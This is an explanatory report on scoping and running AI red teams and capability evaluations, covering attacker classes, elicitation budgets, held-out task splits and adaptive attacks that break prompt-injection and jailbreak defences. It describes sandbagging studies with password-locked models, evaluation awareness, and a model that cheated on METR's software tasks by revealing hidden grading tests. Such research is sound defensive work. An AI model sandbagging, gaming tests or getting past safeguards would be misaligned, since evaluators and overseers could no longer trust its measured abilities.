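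Public red teaming puts part of this programme into practice. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, presented at a 2025 workshop, describes three exercises from late 2024 that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped organise. It argues that the public should be involved because developers' own teams often lack variety and tend to favour the developer's categories of harm over those users would choose.

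| Exercise | Who took part | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Online pilot with NIST | 457 people; any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol | Whether three language models would give harmful food advice, make errors in travel plans or reveal film and TV spoilers |
| In-person event at the CAMLIS security conference | Testers drawn from the pilot's 30 highest scorers, in two teams | Office software from four model owners, against six categories of risk from a NIST list |
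| Singapore government challenge | People attending in person and online | Cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages |

After trying to apply NIST's list of risks, the testers at the conference also had to judge whether it was useful to a red team. The paper says that the Singapore exercise produced data for new benchmarks, but it doesn't say how many failures any of the exercises found, or whether the public found problems that a developer's own team had missed, so its main argument is plausible but untested. Choosing people by score for the second event may also have removed some of the variety that open enrolment brought, although the organisers say the team still came from a broad range of backgrounds.

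One reason to keep the scope narrow is that time is limited. If a four-week test covers ten harms, each gets two working days. Sinha and colleagues recommend that, before a test begins, the team estimate how valuable each part of the system is to the organisation and how likely an attacker is to exploit it. The team can then concentrate on the greatest risks.

Both sides make a valid point, partly because they are considering different tasks. Nobody can rank a harm they haven't thought of, so a wide group of people should help list the harms. But to support a specific claim, testers need to spend most of their time on a few harms. Much of the seven-stage programme is also design review rather than testing, since no attack can settle whether a company should have used AI at all. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* acknowledges that its approach would require organisational changes and tools that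 do not yet exist.

It is harder to agree on who should rank the harms. If a company ranks them by their cost to its own business, even severe harm to outsiders may come last. One remedy is to rank harms to outsiders separately and reserve some testing time for them. The company should also publish a list of the harms it decided not to test, so that the people affected can object.

### The attacker

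The scope should describe what the attacker wants, what they can access at the start, what they know, and how much time and money they have. Without this description, testers tend to attack the way they themselves would. An AI researcher will try an AI researcher's attacks, but real attackers usually prefer something simpler. Microsoft's team cites a study of 100 web pages that appeared to have evaded an AI filter for phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. The attackers used tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo. In one of the team's own tests, a model that usually refused requests for help with illegal activity often complied when the testers put the same request in an image.

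A threat model has to include easier routes to the same harm, even if they bypass the AI. Suppose that testers spend a month failing to extract customer records through a chatbot, while a leaked staff password would open the whole database. Their result is accurate, but an attacker could still get the records. The easier route is also the baseline for judging how much a successful attack adds, just as a web search is the baseline for a harmful answer from a chatbot.

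Some attacks are feasible for almost anyone. RAND, a US policy research organisation, asked experts how feasible various ways of stealing an AI company's research secrets would be for different attackers. The experts judged several to be feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and tricking staff. These methods depend mostly on the company's mistakes and very little on the attacker's skill.

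The amateur is the weakest of five attacker classes that RAND calls operational capacity (OC) categories. RAND introduced them in a 2024 framework for protecting model weights, the parameters needed to run a copy of a model. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes detailed specifications for red-team exercises at AI companies, matched to the three strongest classes. In the table, the attacker descriptions come from RAND and the last column comes from Gekker and colleagues.

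| Class | Attackers | People and time | Budget | Can commercial red teams imitate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | Criminal hacker groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals for several months | Up to $1 million | Generally, though often at high cost |
| OC4 | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | 100 people with varied skills for a year | Up to $10 million | In some cases |
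| OC5 | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | Up to $1 billion | Not fully |

A specification would set the size and expertise of the team, the length of the exercise, the access the testers start with, and the tactics they may use. Gekker and colleagues want it to state the required budget and person-years, because vague guidance lets a company run a weak test and still claim to have complied. The specification would also set deadlines for fixing what the testers find, perhaps two weeks for the most urgent flaws, and require a retest.

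RAND's 2024 framework gives some idea of what an OC3 exercise would involve. Under the framework, a company defending against OC3 attackers should hire an elite outside team with substantial funding, give it access to designs and code, and have it test what an insider could do. An OC4 exercise would need more people and a wider mix of skills, since OC4 attackers combine hacking with human intelligence and physical operations.

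No company can hire the equivalent of an OC5 operation. Gekker and colleagues suggest giving the testers what such an attacker would probably obtain: an insider's login, physical access to buildings, detailed knowledge of the system, and the network access that an attacker could gain through a flaw unknown to the software's maker. A modest team can then test whether the remaining defences hold, although the exercise won't show how hard it would be for an attacker to obtain those advantages.

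So far, however, the specifications are only a proposal. The experts the authors consulted ranked them second among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. Three of the authors, including Gekker, work for Irregular, which sells this kind of testing and could profit from the specifications, as the paper discloses. The specifications for the top class may also have less agreement to build on, because the experts RAND consulted in 2024 agreed much more about what attackers up to OC3 could do than about the two classes above.

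The attacker classes can mislead testers about how much a test covers. RAND groups disgruntled employees and criminal gangs in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same, but the defences overlap only in part. A test that imitates only a gang breaking in from outside therefore covers only part of the class.

The scale also measures the ability to break into a company and steal from it. Someone seeking a chatbot's help with a pathogen may be a competent biologist with no hacking skills, and no OC number describes that person well. For other kinds of test, it makes more sense to borrow the scale's categories (people, time, money, skills and starting access) and fill them in from scratch. Some methods also score the effort a successful attack takes, but the scope has to describe the attacker first.

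### What the scope leaves out

Every test leaves something out, and the scope should list each omission and the reason for it. A tester may skip an attack because it can't work, because another team is covering it, because nobody gave permission, or because the money ran out. Someone who reads only "out of scope" cannot tell which reason applies, and in the last two cases the risk remains and nobody has looked at it.

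A good reason for excluding an attack can stop applying when the system changes. Microsoft's team considers it a waste of resources to try instructions in base64, a text encoding, on a small model that cannot decode them. If the developer later switches to a larger model that can, the attack belongs back in scope.

### A scope for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants its AI customer-service agent to issue refunds. The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, examines any photos of damaged goods and pays the refund. The shop, the figures and the result below are invented. The whole scope of the assessment could fit on one page.

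| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the agent may pay refunds of up to $100 without staff approval |
| Claim | The attacker described below cannot obtain more than $1,000 in total in refunds that the shop's policy forbids |
| System | A copy of the live service with test money: the named model version and settings, system prompt, order and refund tools, photo uploads, memory of past chats, fraud filter, and the payment software that enforces the $100 limit |
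| Harms, in order | Improper refunds; revealing another customer's address or orders; refusing valid claims from honest customers, especially those who write poor English |
| Attacker | One experienced fraudster with 20 customer accounts, three weeks, $10,000 and no help from staff |
| Other users | Honest customers with valid claims, some of them angry or writing in a second language |
| Easier routes to include | Splitting a large claim into several small ones; logging in with another customer's leaked password; sending commands straight to the refund tool; telling the same false story to staff on the phone, for comparison |
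| What counts as an improper refund | Two employees read the policy separately and agree that it forbids the payment |
| Left out | Dishonest staff, because a separate review covers them; theft of the model, which is the supplier's responsibility; languages other than English and Spanish, because the shop has no budget to test them |
| Repeat the test if | The model, system prompt, tools, fraud filter or refund limit changes |

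The claim is about the total because a single refund is too small to matter much. A fraudster who finds a reliable trick will use it again from other accounts. At $100 a time, an attack that costs $10,000 to develop pays for itself after 100 refunds. If the shop keeps the total below $1,000, this attacker loses money. Microsoft's team similarly describes the goal of practical security as making an attack cost more than it earns.

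Photo uploads are in scope because text inside an image can get past safeguards that stop the same words in a chat. The payment software is in scope because it can enforce the $100 limit whatever the model does, provided that it also detects smaller refunds that add up to more than the limit, such as ten of $99. The agreed rules on what the testers may test would have to cover all of this, including the calls to phone staff.

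If the tester obtained $340 in improper refunds, the shop could claim that one experienced fraudster, with these accounts, this budget and three weeks, got that much from this version of the agent, well below the $1,000 limit. The claim would be stronger if the same tester had first defrauded a copy with a known flaw, because otherwise the low total might only mean that the tester wasn't very good.

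The result would not support the claim that the agent can safely pay refunds of up to $1,000. With the higher limit, each successful attack could earn ten times as much. An attack that cost $10,000 to develop would pay for itself after ten refunds instead of 100, so it would attract people with more skill and money than the fraudster described in the scope.

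## How hard to try to bring out a model's abilities

A test of what a model can do depends on the tester's skill. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, but it may also have had a confusing prompt, too little time or a broken tool. Testers who don't try hard enough to bring out its abilities can't rule out these other explanations, and will understate the risk.

The error matters most when a result falls near a threshold. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) but might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. A developer that saw only the 5% result might release the model with weaker protection than it needs.

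In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024), a nonprofit that measures how well AI models can act on their own, gives three reasons to test what a model could do after some improvement. Someone may steal or download the model and train it further. If the developer releases it widely, many users will try many ways to improve its performance. An outside evaluator may also suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail these particular tests.

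### What a failed task means

METR's guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. A spurious failure has little to do with ability, and one small fix removes it from nearly every task. For example, the software may have cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Trade-off failures fall in between, because a fix that helps on one task could hurt on another. An agent that runs out of tokens because it checks every step may need that caution on other tasks.

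Under METR's rules, testers first work on practice tasks, where they repair every spurious failure and try to train or engineer away the others. They can stop once they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. On the final tasks they may still repair spurious failures, but real ones count against the model. If the repairs and reruns lower the score, METR treats this as a sign of gaming, because a developer may want its model to look less capable. METR presents these rules as reasoned guesses and had not run a full evaluation with them before publishing them.

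### The levers

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* reports that elicitation can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Most elicitation methods cost far less than the extra training.

Prompts are usually the easiest place to start. Testers can clarify the task, describe the available tools or ask the model to break a problem into parts. Some failures disappear once the prompt includes a basic fact such as today's date. Many models also have a setting that controls how much they reason before answering. The highest setting isn't always best. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call because accuracy on one of its benchmarks reportedly peaks there.

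The token budget limits how much a model can read and write over a whole task. Raising it may not help if the work no longer fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. To make the work fit, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI replaced earlier steps with the model's own summary of them.

They also let a model submit up to 999 answers in one run. This raised the share of tasks solved by 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. On the exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it didn't. Testers should provide this feedback only if the attacker would have it too. A hacker often sees at once whether an attack has worked, but someone following a model's instructions for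 growing a pathogen may not.

Counting the best of many answers raises a similar problem, because an attacker has to recognise the best one. When McFadyen and colleagues gave no feedback and counted only the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a medical test on which models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it.

A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it run commands, see the results and continue. A poor match between model and scaffold can look like a lack of skill. METR (2026) tested models in several scaffolds, including the commercial coding tools Claude Code and Codex. In multiple runs in Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an automated script that took up most of the attempt but did not print its results, so the model got no information from them.

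Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, is the most intensive method. METR's guidelines treat basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools as a minimum, although few outside testers get enough access to do it on a closed model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that fine-tuning can also hold a model back, because a model trained to imitate people may do worse than one that follows its own, less human strategy. For example, AI agents on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did.

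### How scores rise with the budget

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that recent models benefit from larger budgets on hacking tasks. Earlier models tended to get stuck early and waste any extra tokens, so testers had good reason to keep budgets small. In the newer tests, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Success rates kept rising as budgets grew, and rose further for newer models. Models could solve about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

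In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each gain cost about twice as much as the one before. A single run still cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At $10 a run, five attempts at each task in a 71-task suite, the size McFadyen and colleagues later used, would cost about $3,550 per model.

The token budget also affects estimates of how long a task a model can complete. AISI measures this with an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that for the best current models on its cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

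Small token budgets distort the result because tasks that take people longer also tend to take models more tokens. A cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and these may well be the most dangerous. The Last Ones, a network attack simulated by AISI, would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI has checked the link between human time and tokens only for cyber and software tasks, and individual tasks vary a good deal around the trend.

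McFadyen and colleagues extended the comparison to other subjects. The table shows the average gain when they raised the budget from the largest size in common use. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
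| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

HealthBench's budget was most clearly large enough already, since multiplying it by 625 changed almost nothing. McFadyen and colleagues also describe the two software benchmarks as having little room for improvement, which fits SWE-Bench Pro much better than TerminalBench. The gain on TerminalBench was small mainly because the researchers raised the budget by only about a third, and all six models they tested were still improving when the tokens ran out. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain, because the researchers used only 12 problems, so each is worth more than eight points.

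Newer models usually gained more from large budgets. They solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently, but didn't always use fewer tokens. A small budget can therefore hide much of the difference between an old model and its replacement.

### Keeping practice tasks apart from the final test

All this tuning can also make a score too high. If testers try many prompts and settings on the same tasks they use for the final score, some will do well by luck. *Best Practice* counts this among the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published this guidance for third-party evaluators in July 2026.

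It recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap. Two to five tasks are for exploring by hand, roughly 70 to 80% are for tuning, and roughly 20 to 30% are for the final score. With 100 tasks, this could work as follows:

1. The testers pick four tasks for exploration. They read the model's answers and fix obvious faults in the set-up.
2. They put 72 of the remaining tasks in the tuning set and 24 in the final set. Tasks that share the same trick should go in the same set, or the testers will have tuned for part of the final test.
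3. They try different prompts, settings and tools on the 72 tuning tasks. For every change, they log what they changed, why, and how it affected the score, including changes they later drop.
4. They freeze the best set-up, run it on the 24 tasks that nobody has looked at, and report that score.

Choosing a prompt on the same tasks used for the final score can inflate that score. Suppose testers try 20 equally good prompts, each with a 40% chance of solving any task. If they run every prompt on the 24 final tasks, luck alone will spread the scores around 40%, with a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 24), or 10 percentage points. On average, the best of the 20 will solve about 14 tasks, so the testers would report a score of about 59% for a model whose true rate is 40%.

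If they choose among the prompts using the 72 tuning tasks, the winning prompt's score on those tasks will also be too high, at about 51%. When they run that prompt on the 24 untouched tasks, it will score 40% on average. This result is unbiased but imprecise, because a single run on so few tasks could easily score anywhere from 20% to 60%.

The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb because the number of tasks in each set matters more than its share of the total. A benchmark with 10,000 questions doesn't need 7,000 for tuning. Testers with only 100 tasks and a few simple changes to try might reasonably keep more than 30 for the final score.

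METR's guidelines are less strict about the final set and allow testers to repair spurious failures there. Repairing a crashed tool is sensible, because a task that never ran properly provides no information about the model, but rewriting prompts to correct particular answers is risky. Testers can avoid this by deciding beforehand which faults they may repair and logging each repair. METR also suggests having a third party read the transcripts of failed runs. If the model does much better on the practice tasks than on the final set, testers should also try a less heavily tuned version on the final set, in case the tuning has made the model worse at new tasks.

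The Network's guidance covers automated tests of ability, not red teaming, and builds on more detailed draft guidance from NIST. It also excludes tests of what models tend to do and leaves most of the detail on tool-using agents to other documents. Red teamers who want a single working attack don't need an untouched set of tasks. But if they try 20 attacks on a set of goals and report the best one's success rate on those same goals, they will inflate that rate, just as the testers inflated the score of the best prompt.

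### When the model works against the test

The failures described so far had innocent causes, but a model might also deliberately perform below its ability during a test, which is known as sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied whether testers could catch it. A red team at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models. It trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and left the other three able to perform normally. A separate blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

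In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses. It missed one of the sandbaggers and accused all three honest models of sandbagging, partly because the red team had given models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead it. The sandbaggers were hard to spot because the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model.

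In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test restored both sandbaggers to full performance. It also improved some of the honest models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The blue team still got only two of the five right.

This is more encouraging for elicitation than for detection. A tester who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't have to prove that it was sandbagging, and can train it on an example and use the higher score, much as Taylor and colleagues recommend for now. But the example has to come from the same test, because training on other tests and training against refusals both failed to remove the sandbagging. For the most dangerous tasks, perhaps nobody has a correct answer to train on. The experiment also had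 only one blue team, and its sandbagging models were all built from one base model. A password-locked model may also be easier to unlock than one that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals.

Redwood Research describes a weakness in splitting tasks between training and the final test. Suppose testers randomly assign five of ten dangerous tasks to each, and the only task about colluding with other AI systems ends up in the final test. A model that sandbags only on collusion would behave normally throughout training, so training would not remove the sandbagging. Splitting the tasks prevents inflated scores, but it can also leave this kind of selective sandbagging in place. To reduce this risk, testers should put different tasks of each dangerous kind in both sets. They can also follow METR's suggestion and run the entire procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the procedure recovers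 the ability the model is known to have.

Sandbagging usually requires a model to detect that it is being tested. The Network advises evaluators to look in the transcripts for remarks about being tested and report them with the results, but warns that a model may detect a test without writing anything about it. This evaluation awareness is already a problem for tests of what a model tends to do, but it harms a test of ability mainly if the model then holds back.

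Cheating, by contrast, usually raises the score. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, it detected more cheating than it had in any other public model run in the same kind of scaffold. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

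METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
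| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, because each depends on a guess about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes the model would have failed, and counting it as a success assumes it would have succeeded. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

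METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software and research. It based this less on the elicitation than on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. If there is time, closing the loophole and running the task again is better than choosing among the three figures. The Network also recommends cutting off internet access unless the task needs it, isolating the test environment and using another model to scan transcripts for cheating. Testers should also record the cheating as a separate finding, because a model that can extract hidden source code has shown a skill that matters for hacking, even if it wasn't the skill under test.

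### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget for every model. It makes costs predictable and results easier to compare, but a low budget can make progress look slower than it is. In February 2026, using a cap of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. When it later compared budgets for models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens.

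A fixed rule can also let the budget grow with the task. The example protocol published by METR (2024) allows at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the work. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, a task that takes a person eight hours would have a budget of at least $1,600. Every run in AISI's tests with 50 million tokens cost less than $60, so budgets that evaluators now consider large may still be small by METR's rule.

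Another approach is to keep raising the budget until the score stops improving. To measure the remaining growth, McFadyen and colleagues subtract the score at half the budget from the score at the full budget and divide by log₁₀ 2. They call the growth weak if it is below one percentage point per tenfold increase, or about 0.3 points for the last doubling. On 100 tasks with five runs each, 0.3 points is one or two successes out of 500, so chance alone can determine whether a curve counts as flat. Even a real plateau shows only that more tokens don't help in this set-up. A better scaffold might still raise the whole curve.

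Some curves also keep rising beyond the budget anyone wants to pay for. All ten models in AISI's cyber suite were still improving at 50 million tokens. Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This tends to fall at first as the budget rises, because more attempts have time to finish, and then to rise as hopeless attempts use up tokens. AISI recommends the low point for measuring ability without overspending. It is a good guide to what an ordinary criminal might find worthwhile, but a government that badly wants one success may accept a much higher price.

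The most useful rule for a risk assessment is to try at least as hard as the attacker named in the scope could. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who work alone. If the contractors are more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists, and know all the published techniques, their best result should be an upper limit on what the terrorists could do. AISI similarly tries to match its elicitation to the skills, knowledge and computing power of different attackers. The effort has to be comparable, though, so ten days of work by two researchers cannot show what a criminal group could do in a year.

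Parity also goes out of date. As new scaffolds and training methods appear and tokens get cheaper, an attacker next year may get more out of the same model. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the test and restrict access if the result changes. Once it has released the parameters, it can no longer restrict access, and no red team can match everything the whole research community may try later.

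Testers therefore need a margin for later improvement. METR's protocol adjusts the measured score upward before comparing it with a danger threshold, by an amount that depends on the decision. Releasing a model's parameters requires a larger adjustment than a limited trial on the developer's own servers. Nobody has a reliable formula for the adjustment, but AISI's comparison with five to twenty times more training compute suggests that it could be large if the first round of elicitation was weak. Testers can check the margin by having another team try to beat the score, and by comparing the adjusted score with what people later achieve with the model.

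For most assessments, parity should set the minimum effort. If the score is still rising at that point, the testers should continue or allow a wider margin. To compare models, they can still report scores at a shared fixed budget, as long as nobody mistakes those scores for the limit of what the models can do.

### Does this measure any real user?

If testers put no limit on elicitation, they measure what an attacker could do with endless tokens, a team of specialists and software that confirms when an answer is right. No such attacker exists, so the result can sound alarming while giving a bank or a hospital little information about its real attackers. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley makes a version of this objection to AISI's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated network attack. He calculates that a human expert would have done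 the job faster, more cheaply and more reliably.

He may be right about the price at the time, but a human expert has to be willing to commit the crime and can't attack a hundred companies at once. Almost anyone can already afford runs that cost $10, and AISI points out that the cost per token is falling, so an attack that is too expensive today may become affordable.

None of the stopping rules above requires unlimited effort either. METR asks whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the result, and doesn't expect testers to rule out that one of a hundred strange ideas might work. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the score across a range of budgets, since the high end is informative about well-funded attackers and the low end about people with few resources. For a claim about an amateur with $100, testers should use the score at $100 and count only successes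 the amateur could have recognised. The same result would give almost no reassurance about a foreign intelligence agency.

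## How strong the attack on safeguards should be

When testers measure what a model can do, they can aim to match the effort of the attacker named in the scope. A test of safeguards needs a stronger attack, because that attacker may have help getting past the safeguards. An amateur can copy a jailbreak that an expert has posted online, so safeguards meant to stop the amateur have to stop the expert too.

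### Assume that the attacker knows the design

Cryptographers have already settled part of this question. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy had a full description of how it worked. Only the key, which users could easily change, had to stay secret. Designs leak when employees leave or when someone takes apart a captured machine, and replacing a design is slow and expensive.

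Testers of AI safeguards should know how the filters work and how the developer trained the model to refuse, and should build their attack around those facts. This is called an adaptive attack. Running a list of prompts that worked on older models doesn't qualify, since the developer has probably seen it.

Machine-learning researchers adopted the norm after many published defences had failed. Their early work concerned adversarial examples, such as images subtly altered to fool a classifier. Most attacks on these classifiers use the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to standard attacks, although images that fooled the classifier still existed. The researchers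 designed attacks for each of the seven and broke six completely and one in part.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gave a checklist for anyone proposing a defence, which included stating what the attacker knows and attacking the defence adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences. The people who proposed these defences had tried to test them adaptively, but used attacks that were too weak.

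### Twelve defences against a stronger attacker

Researchers working on language models then repeated the mistake, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Most people proposing a defence tested it with a fixed set of old attacks, or with a general attack program that they had not adapted to the defence and ran on a small budget. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

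In every attack, either a program or people repeatedly proposed an input, observed how the defended system responded, scored the result and revised the input. For seven of the defences, the team ran one automated search on scenarios in which an assistant uses tools and reads text from strangers, making up to 800 attempts at each scenario. The table compares this search with a fixed attack that comes with the benchmark.

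| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
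| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which the search raised to 96%. Attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers, two defences against jailbreaks, succeeded 98% and 100% of the time. StruQ and Data Sentinel, two more defences against planted instructions, failed in every case the team tried.

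The GPT-5 Mini columns give the strongest evidence against fixed attacks. The fixed attack never worked on this model, even with no defence, so it could not have shown whether any of the seven defences helped. The adaptive search could, and it showed that some defences worked better than others. Spotlighting and PIGuard each still held in about half of the scenarios after 800 attempts, though Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break most of the rest.

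Attackers can gain from knowing how a defence is designed. The MELON defence runs a task a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same action both times. It depends on the attacker not knowing about the harmless request. Against one open-weight model, a search for successful attacks worked 95% of the time with full knowledge of MELON and 76% of the time without being told about it, so secrecy helped but fell far short of making the defence effective.

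A defence can also look strong because it stops the assistant from working. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks, but with Protect AI or PIGuard it completed only 39%. Testers should therefore report the success rate on ordinary tasks alongside the attack success rate.

The study left out a promising group of defences in which the assistant plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so planted instructions can't change the plan. The team skipped them because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These designs suit only some tasks, but where they fit, their protection doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. The study's bleak result applies mainly to defences that rely on a model to tell good text from bad.

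### What people added

More than 500 people attacked some of the defences in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, and they beat every challenge. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and a search program attempted, people broke all 29 and the program broke 69%.

That comparison favours the human participants, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, while the program had only one run at each. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of the three broke 75%, and the program outscored the other two. But the participants didn't know they might be facing a defence, so they couldn't plan around it as an informed attacker would.

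A crowd of people and an attack program are useful to testers in different ways. The program costs little to rerun on every new version, and experts don't need to spend time on a defence that it can still break. If the program can't break the defence, skilled people should try before anyone calls the defence strong.

### The attack-potential score

Security laboratories have long had to say how much effort an attack takes. Under the Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, an evaluator scores each attack on five factors and adds up the points. The current version of this points system is in the scheme's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

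| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to a month 4; then 3 more for each extra month up to the fourth (13) and 2 more for each of the next two (17); over six months 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; if there is no adequate window, the attack is impossible |
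| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

"Restricted" knowledge is what a developer shares under a confidentiality agreement, and "critical" knowledge is what only a few of its staff have. The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access, how many copies of the product the attack uses up, and the risk of someone noticing. The total determines the strongest class of attacker that the product can still claim to resist:

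| Total for a successful attack | Attacker needed | Strongest attacker the product can still claim to resist |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High |

A product fails if a single attack below the required level succeeds. The manual's example is a terminal with a secret number of at least four digits. It allows no repeated digits and no runs such as 4567, which leaves 5,026 possible four-digit numbers. An attacker who can safely make 60 guesses an hour needs 42 hours on average to find the number. A layman can do this in a few days with no special equipment, so the attack scores one point in total.

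Suppose an experienced red-teamer finds a universal jailbreak for a hosted chatbot, meaning a single method that works on most harmful requests of a given kind. The first column of the table below gives the scores for this discovery. The second is for a stranger who copies the method from a forum the next day, and the third is for a hobbyist who finds a different jailbreak with a free attack program.

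| Factor | Expert's discovery | Copy from a forum | Hobbyist with a free program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks: 4 | An hour: 0 | One day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 20 accounts, because the developer bans some: 4 | One account: 1 | A few accounts: 1 |
| Equipment | Custom attack software: 4 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
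| Total | 18 (Moderate) | 1 (Basic) | 4 (Basic) |

An evaluator that considered only the expert's attack could say that the chatbot resists Enhanced-Basic attackers, but it could not make any claim based on the other two columns.

### Where the score strains

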